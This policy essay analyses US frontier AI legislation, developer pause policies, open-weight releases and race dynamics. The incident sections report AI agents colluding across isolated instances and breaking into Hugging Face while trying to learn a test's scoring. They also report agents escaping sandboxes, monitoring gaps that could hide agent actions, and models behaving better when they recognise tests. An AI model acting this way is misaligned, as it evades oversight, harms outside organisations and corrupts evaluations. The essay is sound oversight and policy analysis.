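Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest federal proposal so far.

The duties increase with the developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. A company that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. If its spending reached $10 billion and its revenue exceeded $5 billion, it would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization".

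The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not see a draft first and ask for changes. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

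The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding of imminent danger, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. These limits would protect companies from an official who bans a model out of caution or spite. They would also make it hard to keep a model suspended if the danger were serious but slow to develop, because the Secretary would have to find a "present or impending" risk.

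Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might be able to treat one such fine as a business expense. Wilful violations would be crimes, and the threat of prosecution is probably the stronger deterrent.

A more basic flaw is that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, small developers could reach today's frontier without being covered by the bill.

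The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up an office for the Under Secretary's work, which would include writing rules, licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report and advising on emergency orders. The timetable is also slow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, verification might not begin until mid-2028.

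Congress may well pass something different. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

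The July text of the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That would please the Californians but probably not the White House, which in February said it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in Utah that later died in the state senate.

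Senate negotiators have been drafting a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests.

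### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own rules

For now, developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to stop a model. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High for a dangerous ability, and during development as well for one rated Critical. In hacking, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

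On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test result, because a developer that waited for proof would be running the model under weaker safeguards until its evaluators agreed.

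OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Within 27 days, the company had gone from being unsure whether the model was Critical to arguing that its safeguards made a Critical model safe to sell.

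That argument depends heavily on the filters. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release copy of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent. The filtered product may behave much better, but the result suggests that the model itself provides little protection if the filters fail. The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

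The same day, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent this, because the request itself may be harmless. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the problem, which is some evidence that a company's own policy can constrain it when money is at stake. However, outsiders can't tell how bad the results were, or whether OpenAI would have released the model if they had been slightly better.

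### When competitors don't stop

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore remove a promise to stop before having to keep it.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that unconditional pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

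The argument for the change has merit. Suppose a careful developer's model carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a pause would cut that to 3 per cent. During the pause, a reckless rival whose model carries a 10 per cent risk might launch first. Pausing lowers the overall risk only if the chance of that is below about 29 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 4.4 per cent, but if it is 40 per cent, the overall risk rises to 5.8 per cent.

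The argument against pausing works only if the rival really is more dangerous. If both companies' models carry a 5 per cent risk, pausing never makes matters worse. Every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He points to experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing once they were unsure where the danger began. AI companies are similarly unsure where the danger begins and what their rivals would do on reaching it.

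Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file advance plans for particular emergencies, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control. Each plan would include the trigger, the response and the resources set aside for it. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The bond would have to be very large to matter against the profits from a frontier model, but the filings would at least let each company see whether others also intended to stop. Without a registry, officials can still compare successive versions of a company's policy. It is a bad sign if a company moves a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

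### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

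Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. It then moved to contain them. On 26 August it published a technical report on the incident, alongside reports by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

It isn't clear that any American law required a report to the government. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but not if it occurs in a test designed to bring it out. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for loss of control. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm. Even so, the 72-hour reporting deadline would run from when the developer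 had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI could have reported on 23 July, ten days after the attack, and met the deadline.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

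A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, as well as tests and internal work in which those models used tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped, and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

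The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

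Anthropic has had this problem too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A month later the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The pauses were probably costly, but OpenAI chose when to stop, judged its own repairs and decided when to restart. No American law required it to get outside approval before restarting.

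### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Even a long run of good test results can't rule out rare attacks by a model. If an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and it never attacks anything, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 attacks in a million uses. If the model recognises that 800 of the runs are tests and behaves better in them, only the other 200 are informative. The rate could then be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 attacks in a million uses.

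A model with this failure may behave worse with customers or company staff than it did with evaluators, or its written reasoning may include a statement that it is probably in a test. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also check whether a model's behaviour changes when they make the test more or less obvious.

Tests also become too easy. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score shows only a lower bound on its ability. Evaluators can spot this when scores bunch near the maximum while models keep getting better at real work. The cautious response is to treat the model as if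 it had crossed the threshold until somebody builds a harder test. But a company has a strong incentive to keep using the old safeguards, since it can truthfully say that no test has shown them to be inadequate.

### Auditors who need the next contract

Under the White House Accord, each company works with an outside auditor, but the government does not appoint a common auditor and there is no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, so auditors will apply standards set partly by the companies they audit. An auditor that finds too many problems may also not be hired again.

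The FRONTIER Act would limit auditors' conflicts of interest. Auditors and developers could not have a financial interest in each other, and an auditor's payment could not depend on the result. Verifiers would need to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they remained independent. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors. A regulator could reduce the conflict further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from fees on developers.

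As in accounting, warning signs include a company changing auditors after a critical report or suffering a serious incident soon after a clean one. Officials should also look at what the auditor was unable to see. The bill would let companies impose security rules on auditors, including limits on taking notes and copying documents. Those rules protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they could also make it impossible to check a finding later. Verifiers, at least, would have to describe in their reports any important limits on their access.

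The government could do the tests itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine a model before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default. A June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary access, also for up to 30 days.

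### Danger before release

Neither Gottheimer's reviews nor the Senate draft's power to block a release would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. A model that could escape human control might do so while its developer was training it, evaluating it or using it to build the next one, so rules that begin at release would start too late.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to decide under their frameworks whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to sell it. They would also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally at least every three months. Summaries on that schedule are much too slow to catch an attack that lasts three days. Shutting a system down fast also takes preparation. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which Crowell & Moring describe, would require companies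 to maintain the technical means to do it and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Signs of trouble inside a company include agents with access that their task doesn't need, gaps in the monitoring records, and reports of an intrusion from outsiders before the developer has noticed it. An official can see only the last of these from outside. Somebody independent needs continuing access to the company's records and systems to see the others, and the FRONTIER Act would guarantee that access only at the very largest developers.

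## Deciding who gets a model and preparing for its spread

After testing a model, a developer has to decide who can use it. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, let anyone download GLM-5.3 in August 2026, although the model can write complete attacks on software without human help. OpenAI can still change who has access to Astra, but Zhipu can't take back the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded.

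### What a developer can take back

Developers can widen access in steps, and mistakes become harder to correct as they do.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Retrain the model or shut it down | Damage the model has already done |
| Trusted testers | Government institutes and outside evaluators | End the tests or delay the release | Whatever the testers have learned |
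| Vetted customers | For example, security teams at chosen companies | Remove a customer or narrow what the model will do | Attack methods that customers have already found |
| Paid public access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Ban users, tighten filters or withdraw the model | Answers that rivals have saved and can use for distillation |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Withhold later versions | Every copy that people have downloaded |

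OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, announces a model that finds and fixes software flaws. The company is offering it to selected customers and plans to extend access to other trusted defenders over time.

A developer can move through the stages quickly. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and found that it did not refuse requests to help with cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it.

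Kimi K3's licence does little to prevent misuse. TechInformed reports that certain businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that large commercial products must display its branding. Neither condition applies to people who run the model only for themselves. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Most individuals could not own that many, but a criminal group could rent them.

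### Faster progress, tighter races and less concentrated power

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined the effects of openness about source code, science, data, safety methods and developers' goals, as well as finished systems. He expected openness to speed up progress and spread its benefits in the short term, but it could also make the race between developers closer as very advanced AI approached. For example, a company eight months ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety and still lead, but if it publishes everything, its rivals catch up and the same six months put it behind.

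On the other hand, Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that a small group kept the benefits of AI for itself. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of why wide access is valuable. The company used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

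Publishing a model's weights can increase the risks of misuse and careless racing while reducing the risk that someone seizes power permanently. Bostrom's analysis doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given model. He was more confident about sharing safety methods and goals, which a developer can do without publishing weights.

### How much risk a model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing particular models by their marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. An assessor first names the threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states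 the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research too thin to establish the marginal risk.

The test stops people from blaming a model for repeating information found in any library. But a series of releases can each pass the test and still be dangerous together. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent compared with the previous one. Each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the chance is about six times what it was at the start. A regulator can avoid this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date.

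### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the best public evidence on marginal risk comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless type of virus common in gene therapy. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 participants could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

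The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

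The models were least useful for assembling DNA, because their answers often included wrong sequences and the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly. But they had only four hours' training in using AI models, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months.

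The age of the models matters most for decisions about current releases. The trial ended in August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now beat experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and answering questions about failed experiments. Since the trial found a gap between such scores and practical success, higher scores don't prove that novices can now do the work. But if newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they remove one obstacle that held the AI group back. Officials would learn more from repeating the trial with a current model and more participants than from another written test.

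Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose 100 people try to make a pandemic virus over a decade, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill ten million people (all invented figures). The chance of a pandemic is then about 1 per cent. If AI raises each person's chance by a third, expected deaths rise by about 33,000. An official would have to weigh those deaths against the lives the same model might save through medical research, and consider that AI might also encourage more people to try.

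### Safeguards that survive publication

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can rely only on the safeguards trained into the model, and so far those have been easy to remove. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists manipulative prompts. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the newer GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and it could still do most of its normal work (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

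Developers might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They removed documents about biology that could help with weapons from the training data of some models. A program first searched for suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, a second program checked some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

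The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. On the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge with 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models still had much less of it than an unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred rounds.

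This is a big improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. They cite a harmless set of documents and test questions on the subject that cost more than $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone includes with a question. Adding a different safeguard prevented this, but combining supplied documents with further training defeated every defence the researchers tested.

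Filtering works best for specialised facts that most users never need. Knowledge of hacking would be much harder to remove without damaging a model's ability to write secure software. Filtering facts also doesn't remove tendencies such as deception, so it offers little protection against loss of control.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Restricting access to a model also achieves little if someone steals the weights. A thief gets the model without its external filters, and the developer may not find out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues set out five security levels based on the attackers each should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level two professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level three criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four should withstand the routine operations of the most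 capable states, and level five should withstand their highest-priority operations.

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. One of its main recommendations is to store the weights in as few places as possible and limit who can access them. Companies can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. A model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take 26 days, which gives the company much longer to notice the theft.

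The level of security a company needs depends on who might try to steal the model. If a state would gain a military advantage from it, security designed to stop criminals is not enough. An official should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that depends on restricted access but doesn't specify which attackers the company can keep out.

### The adaptation buffer

Even if nobody steals a model, competitors will eventually match it. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured it for hacking by finding the earlier closed models that performed about as well as new open ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a Claude model from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from the previous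 November. The open model was therefore four to seven months behind. Other estimates give somewhat different dates for when an ability first seen in September 2026 would become widely available:

| Estimate | Gap | Wide availability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | January to April 2027 |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | March to July 2027 |
| Barry, hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | March to April 2027 |
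| AISI, general abilities | 4–8 months | January to May 2027 |

The third estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index. Averages like these can hide sudden changes. In July, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3, released the following month, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the buffer on this test lasted about four months. An official who had relied on the July results would have expected a longer buffer.

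AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking and support no conclusions about other abilities. The gap could be longer or shorter for biology, where skill and materials matter more. It may also depend on how followers catch up. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of this kind of training, known as distillation. If the explanation is right, filters on a closed model also slow the spread of the abilities they restrict.

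Defenders can use only part of the time between a closed model's release and the spread of its abilities. Suppose an ability takes five months to spread. If defenders get access a month late, spend two months finding the worst flaws and another month writing fixes, users have one month to install them. Giving defenders access before the general release is the easiest way to give users more time.

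### What the Mythos buffer bought

Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. It restricted the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of research on 13 large American companies that got early access. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies. But Anthropic had chosen the 13, and the gain was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China. The smaller figure is probably more accurate, because large and small companies differ in how many flaws they find. The research also measured disclosed flaws, which are easier to count than prevented attacks.

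Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little sign of disaster. Critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, in a wave that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead.

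The lack of disaster after August is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because by August defenders had spent four months looking for flaws using a model that attackers didn't have. Lambert's stronger argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The October disclosures may also be partly good news, since reported flaws can be fixed.

But fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because software makers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to such corrections for the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It succeeded against all six recent versions the researchers tried, taking 12 to 48 hours for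 each, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). After the researchers reported the flaw that all the attacks relied on, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed despite costing about $100,000. Companies that use AI to find thousands of flaws will therefore have to deliver the fixes faster.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

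If most abilities will spread within months, governments could concentrate on preparing for them instead of trying to limit who has them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of extinction, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, and they want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

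Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce because so many people already know how to build capable models. It could also make society more fragile, because if everyone depends on models from two or three companies, a single flaw can cause failures everywhere. They would put most defences where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice can't determine whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email system can check the address and the link.

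Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As training gets cheaper, keeping a capability rare would mean watching more and more people and computers. She recommends using the adaptation buffer to prepare.

The evidence on hacking mostly supports them. Mediafax relays a Wired report on tests by the company Vals, in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the open model and $17 to $46 with the restricted one. Serious attackers can therefore get a good model at a low price even if the best one is restricted.

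But a buffer exists only if someone withholds the capability for a while. Had Anthropic published the weights of Mythos in April, defenders would have had no head start. Temporary restrictions and resilience are therefore complements, and officials have to compare the length of the buffer with the time that each defence takes:

| Danger | What defenders could do within months | What takes longer |
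|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Find and fix flaws with a restricted model, deliver updates faster, keep offline backups | Replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations that nobody can update |
| Engineered diseases | Stockpile masks, get more DNA suppliers to screen orders | Develop vaccines, clean the air in public buildings, monitor waste water worldwide |
| AI agents out of control | Reduce agents' permissions, rehearse shutdowns, keep manual controls working | Build independent monitoring of large data centres |

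A buffer of four to seven months is long enough for many software fixes but not for a new vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, a record, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. Governments would have to start on the slower defences before anyone demonstrates the ability those defences are meant to counter.

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom recommended it in *Existential Risks* because governments can often influence the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't prevent one forever. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues divide protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. A method for detecting deception in AI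 models would make them safer, while an air filter would defend against an engineered virus. A narrow medical model might replace a general one that could also design weapons.

Suppose a dangerous ability will be public in six months and the defence against it will take nine. If extra funding shortens the work to seven months and developers are persuaded to publish a month later, the defence will be ready in time, but neither change is enough alone.

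The approach works best for protective technologies that can't easily do harm, such as air filters that reduce the spread of disease. It is harder to apply to hacking, where a model that finds flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Governments and companies can influence who gets such a model first, but they can hardly develop its protective uses without also developing its harmful ones.

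### Catastrophes that resilience can't cover

Resilience depends on surviving a harm and having the means to recover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by its severity and how hard it is to stop. In a "deviation", an AI system causes limited damage and people contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still stop it, perhaps at enormous cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, such as human extinction. Backups, manual controls and emergency plans can help with the first two, but they are useful against strict loss of control only if they prevent it.

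Stix and colleagues expect that competition will lead people to give AI systems more access and authority until a malfunction could cause loss of control. People would then have to prevent that malfunction indefinitely. If their precautions had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be 39 per cent. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions that its task requires, which would reduce the chance of a failure and the damage it would cause.

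The adaptation buffer offers little help here, because a system might escape control during testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI systems have only the power people give them, so ordinary limits on access can prevent a catastrophe. This may be right for systems like today's, but it is much less reassuring for a system that can find flaws in the software that enforces those limits.

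Resilience is more promising against engineered diseases. Clean air and good masks work against many airborne germs, including ones that nobody has designed yet, and isolated communities could survive even if these defences failed elsewhere. But an attacker can choose a pathogen that exploits weaknesses in the defences, so a government that has prepared only for influenza remains exposed.

Staged release may increase the risk that someone seizes power permanently. If a few companies and their governments get each new capability six months early, they are always six months ahead of everyone else. Releasing weights openly or giving early access to institutions in many countries would reduce that advantage. Delaying wider release also does not protect against the gradual loss of human influence, because no single capability marks its beginning. Defences that make AI safer to use could even encourage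 people to hand more decisions to it.

An official could therefore treat capabilities differently according to how much harm one successful misuse could do. For most hacking abilities, a few months of restricted access followed by wider release is reasonable, provided defenders use the time to prepare. For help with pandemic pathogens, developers should have to show that defences work before they publish the weights, however long that takes. If nobody knows of an adequate defence, the only protection is to withhold the capability, which works only until another developer reproduces it.

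## Slowing or stopping development across countries

A company that withholds a dangerous model gains only as much time as its rivals need to build one like it. A longer delay would require the rivals to hold back too, including those in other countries, and no government has authority over all of them.

### Why racing developers skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The result also depends on the teams' enmity towards each other, which ranges from none, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to full, where it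 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), capped at 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the gap in skill between the weakest and the strongest possible team, in the same units as safety. If μ is 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety. A wider range of skill also increases safety, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

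More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. If two bitter rivals know each other's skill, the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows, and none if the two are level. With μ at 1, this knowledge raises the average risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

### What would make caution pay

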